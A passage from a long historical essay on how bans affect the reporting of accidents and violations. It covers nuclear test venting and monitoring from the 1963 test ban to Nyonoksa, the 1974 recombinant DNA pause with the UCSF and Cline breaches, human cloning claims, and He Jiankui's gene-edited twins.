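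The two superpowers had by then set off more than 550 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Both stopped testing in the atmosphere, but each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. In the early 1970s the Pentagon used French explosions in the Pacific to collect data on weapons effects, and in 1973 it won approval to use helicopters to send radar signals through a mushroom cloud. State Department officials had warned that such close observation could count as taking part in the tests.

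Underground explosions sometimes vent, releasing gas or dust through cracks in the ground. The negotiators never discussed how much escaping debris would break the treaty, and American agencies were soon arguing about it. U. Alexis Johnson set out the dispute in 1964 in *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, wanted to develop nuclear explosives for digging canals and harbours. It proposed that debris should count as "present" abroad only above the levels in health-protection guides. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency answered that nothing in the treaty exempted small amounts. The Soviet government later interpreted the treaty's debris clause as covering radioactive particles but not gases.

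In an earlier leak, in March 1964, a small device called Pike vented radioactive debris in Nevada. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that measurable debris might have drifted into Mexico. Bundy saw only a remote possibility that anyone would accuse the United States of violating the test ban. He noted that there was no evidence that the Mexican authorities had been able to measure the debris, which corresponds to a low q in the reporting inequality.

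### The Soviet explosion of January 1965

On 15 January 1965 Soviet engineers set off a bomb of about 140 kilotons under a riverbed at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. The explosion, known as Chagan, began a programme of nuclear civil engineering and left a crater about 400 metres wide that became a lake. American instruments detected the seismic signal, and the US Air Force then collected debris over Japan.

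President Johnson's advisers met on 19 January to decide what to say. John McCone, the director of the CIA, thought the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to announce that it had not. The advisers expected Japanese scientists to find the debris and report it, so they decided to make an announcement first. That evening the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) reported "a certain amount of venting", too little to cause measurable exposures, and said that the State Department had asked Moscow for information. It mentioned the treaty but did not allege a breach.

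Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, offered the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, an excuse by suggesting that someone might have misjudged the bomb's yield or the right depth. Three days later Dobrynin complained about Kiwi, an experiment on 12 January in which American engineers had deliberately let a rocket reactor destroy itself in Nevada. According to the source notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, he said that the complaint had nothing to do with Rusk's inquiry, then remarked that both events "may have been accidents". But his government's formal reply on 25 January said in effect that no debris could have crossed the border, so the treaty did not apply. Rusk told Dobrynin that debris clearly had crossed, and a written American note repeated this in February.

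Some American politicians did not believe the leak was an accident. At a closed briefing that month, recorded in the CIA's *DCI Briefing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1965), Senator Bourke Hickenlooper called the test a deliberate violation. He had a point, because an explosion can't dig a crater without breaking the surface. The engineers certainly meant some debris to leave the ground, though they may not have meant it to reach Japan.

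In his 1965 denial, Dobrynin closely followed the wording of the treaty, rejecting exactly what it had made unlawful. Before 1963, the Soviet Union had carried out more than 200 atmospheric explosions, which spread debris across borders without breaking any such rule. Dobrynin's denial is better evidence that a ban can produce a false denial than anything from Aralsk or Sverdlovsk, where Soviet officials had other strong reasons for silence.

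It is odd, though, that they denied a leak the Americans had already detected. With q close to 1, the inequality predicts an admission if C, the penalty for a failed cover-up, exceeds R, the penalty for reporting. But C was small here, since a false denial brought another diplomatic note, while an admission would have given the United States a written confession to a breach. Better instruments could not change that choice unless someone also raised the penalty for lying.

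American excavation tests raised questions under the same clause. The Soviet embassy complained about one in April 1965. In early 1969, after the United States agreed to study blasting a harbour at Cape Keraudren in Australia, Dobrynin asked whether the plan was consistent with the treaty. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the acting secretary of state replied that government lawyers were still working on the question of debris. Nobody built the harbour, and the United States had fired its last cratering explosion in December 1968. The treaty was one of several obstacles, but it did discourage work that was bound to leak.

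### The agreement to keep quiet

For a few years each side publicised the other's leaks. In April 1966 a weapons test called Pin Stripe cracked the ground in Nevada and sent a radioactive cloud towards the Midwest. Officials took a herd of dairy cows off pasture, measured people's thyroids and found no health risk. The Soviet military newspaper *Red Star* called it a "tragic incident". American newspapers covered a large leak from a Soviet explosion of about 1.2 megatons on 27 October 1966.

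When American diplomats raised that leak and another from December, Dobrynin denied both. The Americans proposed talks to settle what the treaty meant. In February 1967 he replied that Moscow would consider talks but wanted the inquiries to stop in the meantime, because people could use them to undermine the treaty. Newspaper coverage ended later that year. The National Security Archive suggests that State Department officials had stopped passing information to reporters, or that editors had lost interest.

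In December 1971 Holsey Handyside of the State Department told a British diplomat that the United States had counted six Soviet leaks in the past year and did not raise every leak with Moscow. It protested to build a record for Congress, to encourage better containment and to have an answer to any Soviet propaganda. It also wanted to remind Moscow of "the existing gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents", which Handyside thought helped both countries. News of leaks fed opposition to nuclear testing in general, and both governments wanted to go on testing. The agreement may never have been explicit. A Soviet diplomat who invoked it a month later thought it meant not mentioning small leaks even in private.

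The private protests continued for years. *Telegram 133038 From the Department of State to the Embassy* shows that by June 1975 the United States had complained about 19 Soviet explosions. It told Moscow that it expected the Soviet government to take precautions that worked. *Telegram 92577 From the Department of State to the Embassy* contains the Soviet reply to a later complaint. Moscow denied any breach and said that the testers had ruled out a fallout of "particles" abroad. In the same note, it accused the United States of letting radioactive "products" escape across its own borders in January and February 1976. "Products" is a vaguer word than "particles" and could include gases, which Moscow left out when it discussed its own tests.

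The American public learned of the protests only in May 1986, just after the Chernobyl reactor accident. For nearly twenty years, both governments had known about leaks that they kept from people living under the clouds. Each was good at detecting the other's accidents but had little interest in publicizing them, because it had its own tests to protect. The treaty contributed to the silence, since both sides could tell themselves that publicity would endanger it. The leaks were still far smaller than the fallout from hundreds of open-air explosions, so the ban on atmospheric tests helped public health much more than the secrecy harmed it.

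### Baneberry and better containment

The American programme improved after an accident that nobody could have hidden. On 18 December 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission exploded a device called Baneberry several hundred feet below the Nevada desert. About three and a half minutes later the ground cracked, and radioactive dust rose to 8,000 feet. A mistake by the test controller delayed the warning to a camp housing hundreds of workers, and 86 people needed decontamination. The story was on front pages the next day.

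The Environmental Protection Agency traced the radioactivity to International Falls, Minnesota, on the Canadian border, where the treaty's prohibition begins. Canadian diplomats then reported finding fresh debris on their side. Keeny noted in *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau* that no foreign government except the Soviet one had officially raised such a detection before. The Canadians spoke "in low key" and said they would neither protest formally nor treat the leak as a violation. Dobrynin complained on 6 January 1971, at first without claiming that Soviet instruments had found anything. The American official who received him gave him a note about leaks from Soviet tests in December 1970.

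The commission stopped underground testing for six months and spent heavily on containment. Baneberry had released about 6.7 million curies of radioactivity, and all the American underground tests from 1971 to 1988 together released less than a hundredth of that. Soviet tests went on leaking, although the State Department thought that Soviet testers had taken some precautions in 1973. The treaty bound both countries equally, so it can't explain the difference. The National Security Archive points out that Moscow faced no major problem with public opinion and spent little on preventing leaks. Bomb size may also have contributed, since several of the worst Soviet leaks came from explosions of about a megaton.

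### Kyshtym, an accident that broke no ban

On 29 September 1957, dried-out salts exploded in a tank of liquid waste at the Mayak plutonium works, near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals, after the tank's cooling failed. Fallout contaminated a strip about 300 km long, and the authorities moved more than 10,000 people over the next two years. A regional newspaper attributed the glow in the sky to the northern lights. No treaty limited nuclear waste or nuclear testing at the time, so the Soviet government had no treaty violation to hide.

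The accident remained almost unknown abroad until 1976, when the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned it in a British magazine. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Soon afterwards, American nuclear officials visiting the Soviet Union showed their hosts a newspaper article, apparently about the accident. The hosts said they knew nothing of it, according to a record by the NRC, the American reactor regulator. Moscow admitted the explosion in 1989. American intelligence had picked up reports of it decades earlier but hadn't published them either.

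The world heard about Chagan's debris after four days and about Kyshtym after nineteen years, although Kyshtym did far more damage to the people nearby. Military secrecy was enough to hide an accident without a ban. Chagan was different because its debris drifted over other countries, while the Kyshtym fallout came down inside the Soviet Union. The US Air Force had been looking for Soviet bomb debris since the 1940s, long before the test ban, but the ban gave Washington a reason to extend the search. In 1964 and 1965 the United States secretly arranged to equip British-run monitoring stations in places as far apart as Fiji, Mauritius and Pakistan.

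### A worldwide monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted by the United Nations in September 1996, also forbids underground tests. The Council on Foreign Relations notes in *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that it covers explosions for civilian purposes. Another civilian explosion like Chagan would therefore break the treaty even if no debris crossed a border. Under this treaty, a leak matters mainly as evidence of a nuclear explosion.

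An organisation in Vienna collects data from a network designed to have 321 monitoring stations, most of which now operate. Seismometers record vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones listen to the oceans, and other sensors detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Together they can give the time, place and rough size of an explosion within hours, but they usually can't prove that it was nuclear. The planned network includes 80 radionuclide stations to provide that proof, which draw air through filters and measure the radioactive particles they catch. Half of them are also meant to detect xenon, a gas that can seep through rock when everything else stays underground. Analysts use weather records to work out where the air came from.

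Seismic stations recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, but radioactive xenon was harder to detect. A Canadian station found xenon after the first test, and no station found any after the second. After the third, in February 2013, xenon reached a Japanese station only 55 days later. Good containment protects people downwind, but it also removes the best proof of a nuclear test. Specialists at a workshop on monitoring discussed leaks as a means of detection and, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Das Puffen Boomer* (2009), often joked grimly about Baneberry.

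The network is less reliable at detecting very small explosions, which can be hard to distinguish from earthquakes and mining blasts. Under the treaty, inspectors can visit a suspicious site, but only after the treaty enters into force. The stations also belong to the countries where they stand, so a government under suspicion may control some of the nearest instruments.

An explosion on 8 August 2019 made this last weakness obvious. It happened at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, and killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. The defence ministry blamed a liquid-fuelled rocket engine and said that radiation was normal. Officials in the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation, then removed the notice from their website. Hospital staff in Arkhangelsk later told journalists that nobody had warned them that their patients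 were contaminated, much as doctors at Sverdlovsk had treated anthrax without knowing it. Two days after the explosion, Rosatom acknowledged that the work had involved a radioactive power source. American officials concluded that a crew had been recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the sea when its reactor started a chain reaction.

Two Russian radionuclide stations, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data to Vienna on 10 August, and two more stopped on the 13th. The operators reported communication problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that the accident was outside the test-ban organisation's remit and that sending data was voluntary. He was probably right about the law, because the treaty was not in force and nobody had tested a bomb. Nyonoksa resembles Kyshtym more than Chagan, since officials were protecting a secret weapon and no test ban prohibited what they were doing.

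The missing data did not hide the accident. Stations elsewhere had recorded the blast, and when four stations stopped sending data within days of it, that became news too. The Dubna and Kirov stations later resumed transmitting and began to send the missing data. Russia's weather service eventually published a list of short-lived isotopes that pointed to a reactor. But a government that can switch off the nearest instruments can at least delay the most informative measurements, and a two-week delay is serious for people who need to know what they have breathed in.

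### The test ban in 2026

The comprehensive treaty had still not entered into force on its thirtieth anniversary in September 2026, because several countries that must ratify it had not done so. The United States and China have signed but never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, most nuclear powers have observed a testing moratorium since the 1990s, and North Korea has not tested since 2017. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, describes every signatory as compliant.

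President Trump accused Russia and China in late 2025 of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny, and the United States and Russia each threatened to resume testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). If the accusation concerns very small explosions, the treaty's monitoring network may be unable to confirm or refute it, and the inspections that might do so cannot begin until the remaining required countries ratify the treaty. Funding problems now also threaten the network itself, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

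## The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and the rules that followed

The treaties on biological weapons and nuclear tests bound governments, which could hide accidents behind military secrecy. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues around the world to stop some experiments voluntarily. Most of these colleagues worked in universities and wanted to publish their work, and as one would expect, there was less concealment. But two later cases show that university scientists could also keep quiet when they had broken a rule.

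To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and inserts DNA from another species. The biologist then puts the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA each time it divides.

### The voluntary pause

In 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, suggested that his student Janet Mertz splice a monkey tumour virus into a virus that infects bacteria, then insert the combined DNA into bacteria. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes, and Berg dropped the idea. By 1974 scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment, and Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he "was really shocked".

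That July a committee led by Berg published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would make bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or newly able to produce toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself. The committee urged caution with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it. It acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and proposed an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do.

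Many scientists protested the pause, but it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a US bioethics commission in 1997, Cook-Deegan says only that there are no known violations. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so someone could have broken the pause in secret. But anyone who wanted credit for an experiment covered by the pause would have had to publish it, which would have revealed the violation.

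### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Most were scientists, but *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) notes that companies and government agencies also sent representatives, and that 16 journalists attended. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should resume after the seven-month pause, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The precautions would be strictest at the start and change as people learned more. Experiments with highly dangerous germs or toxin genes would still have to wait.

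The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules and issued stricter guidelines of its own in June 1976. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, lists six classes of experiment that they ruled out for the time being:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms or from certain cancer viruses
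- deliberately splicing in genes for very powerful toxins
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species
- releasing any organism that contains recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes drug resistance they would not acquire naturally, where this could make a useful drug less effective
- growing more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless NIH's advisory committee made an exception

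The rules allowed all other experiments at one of four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to sealed cabinets with built-in gloves. Some experiments also required a weakened bacterium and a vector that the NIH director had certified as safe. A vector is the plasmid or virus that carries the foreign DNA. The head of each project had to report containment problems to NIH in writing.

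The original guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), in its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). NIH kept paying for most of the work but made safety a condition of the money, so the guidelines were neither a criminal ban nor a funding ban in the usual sense.

### The insulin gene at San Francisco

In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone, or copy in bacteria, the gene for insulin. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid from the laboratory of their colleague Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter. In mid-January NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322 but wanted more data before the director certified it. Boyer phoned his laboratory with the news, and someone there told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been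 in the country for six months. Ullrich thought the approval meant he could use the plasmid. William Rutter, the department head, agreed to the experiment without checking. Another researcher, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

Ullrich and others learned at a meeting on 4 February that NIH had not certified the plasmid pBR322. They made no new clones after that but kept growing and studying the ones they had. On 1 March William Gartland, who ran NIH's recombinant DNA office, told the laboratory's director, Howard Goodman, that nobody could use the plasmid yet. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. Goodman told Rutter two days later.

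In mid-March Rutter telephoned DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science, who had chaired the committee behind the guidelines. Rutter later testified that he meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". The two men agreed that the laboratory should destroy the clones and decided against a formal report. By the university's account, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then cloned the gene again in another plasmid, pMB9, which NIH certified on 18 April. Rutter and Goodman announced the cloning at a press conference in May and did not mention the breach.

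The university's biosafety committee heard rumours through a technician in May, but not enough to realise that anyone had broken the rules. Gartland apparently first heard of the breach on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, telephoned him. NIH's deputy director had thus known about six months before the office responsible for the guidelines. Wade's story appeared on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists in the field were asking how the Californians had worked so fast, since a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. The California researchers admitted the breach but told reporters they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their mistake.

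A federal judge who heard a patent dispute between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly in 1995 found that this was not the whole truth, in findings that Cook-Deegan reprints. In late March 1977 Rutter and Goodman had sent each other identical registered letters recording that they were keeping the purified DNA. The judge thought the letters could only have been meant to stop either man from blaming the other. At the trial both said they had later destroyed the DNA as well, but the judge did not believe them. Walter Gilbert, who had led the rival Harvard group, compared Ullrich's notebooks with the published article and concluded that DNA sequences credited to pMB9 had come from pBR322, and the judge agreed.

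Money was also involved. On 15 March 1977 Goodman called Genentech, a young biotechnology company, and noted: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." In November Rutter told a Senate subcommittee that commercial interests had not motivated the use of the plasmid. The judge found that Rutter had not been candid.

Investigations by NIH and the university ended in "no further action". The judge in 1995 did penalize the university by ruling that it could not enforce its patent. But in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, reversed that ruling because breaking NIH's guidelines was irrelevant to whether the invention deserved a patent. It upheld a separate finding that the disputed claims were invalid because the university had described the rat gene but not the human one.

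Charles Thomas of Harvard, who had broken no rule, fared worse in the short term. He had called the dangers of recombinant DNA "imaginary". In late 1977, an environmental group found that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months before investigators concluded that the only problem was paperwork. His case shows that R, the penalty for coming forward, could have looked large to Rutter and Goodman even though NIH never punished them.

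They also had reason to fear for the whole field. Congress took up 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach that spring might have produced a much stricter law. A prompt report of an honest mistake might instead have persuaded Congress that the guidelines were working.

### Martin Cline's patients

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by inserting healthy genes into patients' bone marrow cells. He applied to UCLA's committee on human experiments in May 1979. To stay outside the recombinant DNA guidelines, he proposed to cut the genes out of their plasmids first. Cline resisted the committee's request for outside reviewers because he did not want competitors to learn his ideas. Four consultants eventually judged the experiment premature.

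In July 1980, before UCLA's committee had decided on his proposal, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Jerusalem and a 16-year-old girl in Naples. The Israeli hospital's committee had approved a version of the treatment without recombinant DNA, and the head of one clinical division in Italy had given oral approval. Cline used recombinant DNA in both patients after telling them he would not. UCLA's committee rejected his proposal within days of the treatments.

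Rumours spread among blood researchers. When John Fletcher, an NIH ethicist, telephoned Cline, Cline denied having done the experiments. NIH wrote to UCLA in September, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that UCLA then asked Cline to step down temporarily as a division chief. He later resigned the post.

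*UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), the Departmental Appeals Board's ruling on Cline's appeal, lists the penalties NIH imposed. NIH withheld $162,283 from one grant, required its approval before any new research on people or with recombinant DNA, and sent its report on Cline to the panels judging his future applications. Cline argued that UCLA's committee had been slow and lacked expertise. The board upheld the penalties, reasoning that a faulty process did not excuse ignoring it.

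Cline's case is an example of displacement because he went abroad to do an experiment that he could not get approved at home. But the American rules still applied to his work in Israel and Italy because his employer, UCLA, had promised the government that its staff would follow them, and because NIH money had paid for the early stages. Funding conditions can apply to a researcher's work abroad, but national criminal laws often do not.

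### Hidden breaches and hidden accidents

A hidden breach is a concealed violation, and a hidden accident is a concealed leak, exposure or injury. The San Francisco case was only a hidden breach. No bacteria are known to have escaped, and tests in May 1977 suggested that pBR322 was safer than the certified plasmid that replaced it.

Cline's case was also a hidden breach, but it came closer to a hidden accident. Soon after the treatment, the woman in Israel was hospitalized with a dangerous heart rhythm. Cook-Deegan thinks iron in her heart muscle was a much more likely cause than the treatment, but nobody could be sure because Cline had never tested the full procedure in animals. Both patients lived for more than a decade. After he got home, Cline phoned the Israeli doctors and told them what he had used. If he had hidden that from them too, they would have been looking for side effects of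 the wrong treatment.

Hiding a breach of the rules can lead scientists to hide a later accident, because reporting the accident could reveal the breach. If a flask of pBR322 bacteria had broken in late February 1977, the project's leaders would have had to report any failure of containment, and an honest report would have named the plasmid. There is no evidence that such an accident happened, so the two cases are evidence that scientists hide violations, but only indirect evidence that they hide accidents.

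### Why most researchers complied

The pause was short, and the researchers who called for it knew how it was supposed to end. They included the people best placed to break it. Under the guidelines, a laboratory that wanted to use a new plasmid could send data to NIH and wait for a decision. Talbot writes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that NIH relaxed the rules substantially in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. Cook-Deegan suspects that more people would have broken the rules if they had been more burdensome or less flexible.

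The possible loss of grants mattered too, because most university biologists depended on them. The threat of losing them works only while the government is still paying, so it gave the government no leverage over James Grifo, who paid for his embryo research with clinic fees.

However, researchers at San Francisco worked under all of these conditions and still hid a breach that had begun as a misunderstanding. The conditions gave people good reasons to obey the rules but much weaker reasons to admit breaking them. NIH had no rule protecting those who reported honest mistakes, and a laboratory that stopped to report one could lose a patent to a competitor.

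Competitors, gossip and reporters exposed these cases. The San Francisco story reached the public about seven months after the researchers learned of their mistake, and Cline's took three months. Since these stories came out within months and no breach of the original pause has surfaced in fifty years, it is more believable that nobody broke it. But rivalry between researchers also encouraged secrecy before the cases were exposed, and Yi (2025) finds that by the late 1970s arguments about competition and patents were increasingly overshadowing concerns about safety.

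### The critics' case

Many biologists came to think that the pause had guarded against a very small danger. In June 1977 a meeting of experts concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. By 1983, Talbot wrote, scientists had made millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years without demonstrating any hazard. This is strong evidence about the ordinary experiments, but weaker evidence about the most dangerous ones, which the rules had kept most people from doing. If the risk was small, there were also few serious accidents to hide, so the good record is little evidence of how the same scientists would have behaved after a deadly one.

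Other critics objected that the guidelines left out private companies. None of the 16 bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate, so no national law required companies to follow the rules or report accidents. Some states and cities acted on their own. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-containment experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents heard more than 75 hours of testimony. None of the panelists had known anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. In early 1977 the city let the work resume under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

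NIH formally invited companies to register their experiments in 1980, promising to protect their trade secrets. By then industrial work was well under way. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) notes that development of the first commercial product, human insulin, began before federal guidelines for large-scale production existed. Many companies did send information to NIH, and Cook-Deegan found that privately funded researchers generally followed the guidelines. But a company that did not report an accident broke no federal recombinant DNA rule, and NIH could not penalize it by withdrawing a grant, because it had none.

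## Human cloning and gene-edited babies

Most private fertility clinics, like the early biotechnology companies, had no federal grants to lose. This became a worry in February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Many governments responded with legal bans on cloning people, and nobody has verified a cloned human birth since. But in November 2018 the world learned that a Chinese scientist had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. He had deceived the authorities for about twenty months while confiding in dozens of colleagues.

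To clone an animal as the Scottish team did, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell and transfer the resulting embryo to a womb. Reproductive cloning means doing this to produce a baby. Therapeutic cloning starts the same way, but scientists destroy the embryo after a few days to obtain stem cells for research or treatment.

### Bans on cloning after 1997

President Clinton withheld federal money from reproductive cloning, and his bioethics commission recommended a voluntary moratorium in the private sector and a federal law against the practice. In January 1998 a Chicago scientist, Richard Seed, announced that he would clone a human. Medical organisations, the biotechnology industry and many scientists opposed the bills that followed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning*, and Congress passed none of them. The Food and Drug Administration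 (FDA) claimed it already had authority over cloning experiments. Some lawyers expected a court to disagree, because courts do not treat pregnancy as a disease.

By early 2002 five American states had banned human cloning. California's ban covered only human eggs, so a scientist who used a cow's egg would not have broken it. Nineteen countries had signed a Council of Europe protocol against reproductive cloning, and Britain had passed its own law.

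In January 2002 a panel of the US National Academies unanimously recommended a legal ban on human reproductive cloning, with substantial penalties. Its report, *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (National Research Council, 2002), found that few attempts to clone animals succeeded, that many clones died late in pregnancy and that the newborns were often abnormal. The panel did not trust a voluntary moratorium like the one of 1974, which had relied on scientists' support and their dependence on federal grants. Many private clinics already had much of the technology for cloning, and several groups had said that they would go ahead. The panel also noted that a clinic could avoid ethics review by calling its work "innovative therapy" instead of research. It wanted a fresh review of the science within five years to check whether the ban was still justified.

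Hardly anyone in these debates defended cloning babies, but people disagreed about cloning embryos for stem cells. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have outlawed both, but it stalled in the Senate. The same dispute blocked a proposed United Nations treaty. *The move to preserve therapeutic cloning* (Birmingham, 2003) describes how some 40 countries, led by Costa Rica and supported by the United States, demanded a ban on all cloning. Another 14, including Britain and China, wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country decide about the rest. In November 2003 a UN working group voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter for two years. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration.

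### The claims of Clonaid, Antinori and Zavos

On 27 December 2002 the company Clonaid announced that a cloned girl, Eve, had been born somewhere outside the United States. Clonaid was founded by the leader of the Raelians, a sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth. Its managing director promised that genetic tests would prove the claim, but Clonaid never released any results, saying that the parents feared legal action and the loss of their child. It later claimed on its website that 13 cloned babies were alive. A Florida lawyer sued unsuccessfully to make the sect produce Eve.

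Clonaid said Eve was a clone of the woman who gave birth to her, so the two would have had the same nuclear DNA. An independent laboratory could easily have checked this with a blood sample from each.

In April 2002 Severino Antinori, who ran a fertility clinic in Rome, claimed three women, two in Russia and one in an Islamic country, were carrying cloned embryos. His former partner, Panos Zavos, disputed this. In October 2003 Zavos announced he had frozen a ten-cell cloned human embryo, but offered no data. Robert Lanza, whose company had cloned about 100 cows, said Zavos would probably not have frozen the embryo at that stage unless it had stopped dividing. In January 2004 Zavos said he had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman. Two weeks later he said the pregnancy had failed.

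These people seem to have exaggerated their work rather than hidden it. The bans still affected what outsiders could learn, because they gave Clonaid a believable excuse for withholding the evidence. If Antinori or Zavos did transfer cloned embryos, there is no independent record of what happened to the women.

### Whether the bans prevented a cloned birth

The lack of a verified clone is weak evidence that the bans worked, because cloning a person was also extremely difficult. The Scottish team produced one lamb, Dolly, from 277 cloned embryos. Women in fertility treatment typically provide 10 to 20 eggs each, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). At that rate, a cloner would have needed eggs from roughly 14 to 28 women for a single birth, and many surrogate mothers. Mark Westhusin, who helped clone the first cat, thought finding the eggs,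 the surrogates and a willing team was the biggest obstacle. In 2003 some specialists doubted that the technique could work in primates.

Hwang Woo Suk and his team at Seoul National University in South Korea worked openly on therapeutic cloning, with a supply of eggs from women they paid, including junior scientists in their own laboratory. In 2004 and 2005 they reported making stem cells from cloned human embryos, but the university found that they had fabricated the results. If a prominent laboratory working openly could not get even that far, a secret clinic was unlikely to produce a healthy baby. Technical difficulty is a weaker explanation for the lack of known human clones since 2018, when Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys. The bans may have mattered more after that, although few people have much reason to want a clone.

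American regulators had some effect. In April 2001 the FDA investigated a Clonaid laboratory in West Virginia, which closed soon afterwards. Clonaid's next big announcement was of a birth abroad, which would be an example of regulation pushing research overseas if Clonaid had actually cloned anyone.

### He Jiankui's experiment

Editing an embryo was much easier than cloning one. By early 2017 a few Chinese groups had used CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. He Jiankui (He is the family name), a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, planned to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to infect cells, and start pregnancies with the edited embryos.

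Chinese health ministry guidelines on assisted reproduction appeared to forbid making gene-edited babies, but Caixin's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* found it unclear how violators would be punished. In the reporting inequality, the penalty for admitting the work was uncertain but did not look large.

The fullest account of what followed is Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, published in 2019. On 7 March 2017, He Jiankui submitted an application with seven signatures of approval to the ethics committee of a private hospital in Shenzhen. In it he promised babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera. The hospital later said that its committee had never met about the project and that it suspected forgery. *Scientist Forged Ethical Reviews for CRISPRed Babies*, by Grens, reports that investigators for Guangdong province concluded in January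 2019 that the ethics documents were fabricated. The investigators did not publish their evidence.

In June 2017 the first two couples came to the university to discuss taking part, and six more couples enrolled later. The man in each couple had HIV, which drugs kept under control. The fertility treatment included washing the sperm, which already prevented a father from infecting his child, so the editing was meant only to protect the children later in life. The couples signed forms that described the editing, but if the ethics approval was forged, they agreed without the independent review that approval implies.

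Chinese rules barred people with HIV from this kind of fertility treatment, so the team arranged for other people to take the men's blood tests. The couples knew that the embryos had been edited, but according to the state news agency Xinhua's account of the later trial, the doctors who transferred them did not. If a pregnancy had gone wrong, these doctors, like those at Sverdlovsk, would have lacked the most important fact about the case.

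In January 2017, He Jiankui told a small scientific meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". That July, he warned a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor that "a single case of failure may kill the entire field", but did not mention that his own trial had begun.

A first transfer of an edited embryo failed. By April 2018 another woman was pregnant, and that autumn she gave birth to twin girls, known by the pseudonyms Lulu and Nana. He Jiankui and his publicist planned to announce the births together with a scientific paper, after a summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. But *Nature*, where he submitted the paper, required authors to enter clinical trials in a public registry, so on 8 November he filed a description of the trial with the Chinese registry. The registry told him that it did not meet the requirements,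 but the reporter Antonio Regalado found the documents online, and *MIT Technology Review* published the story on 25 November.

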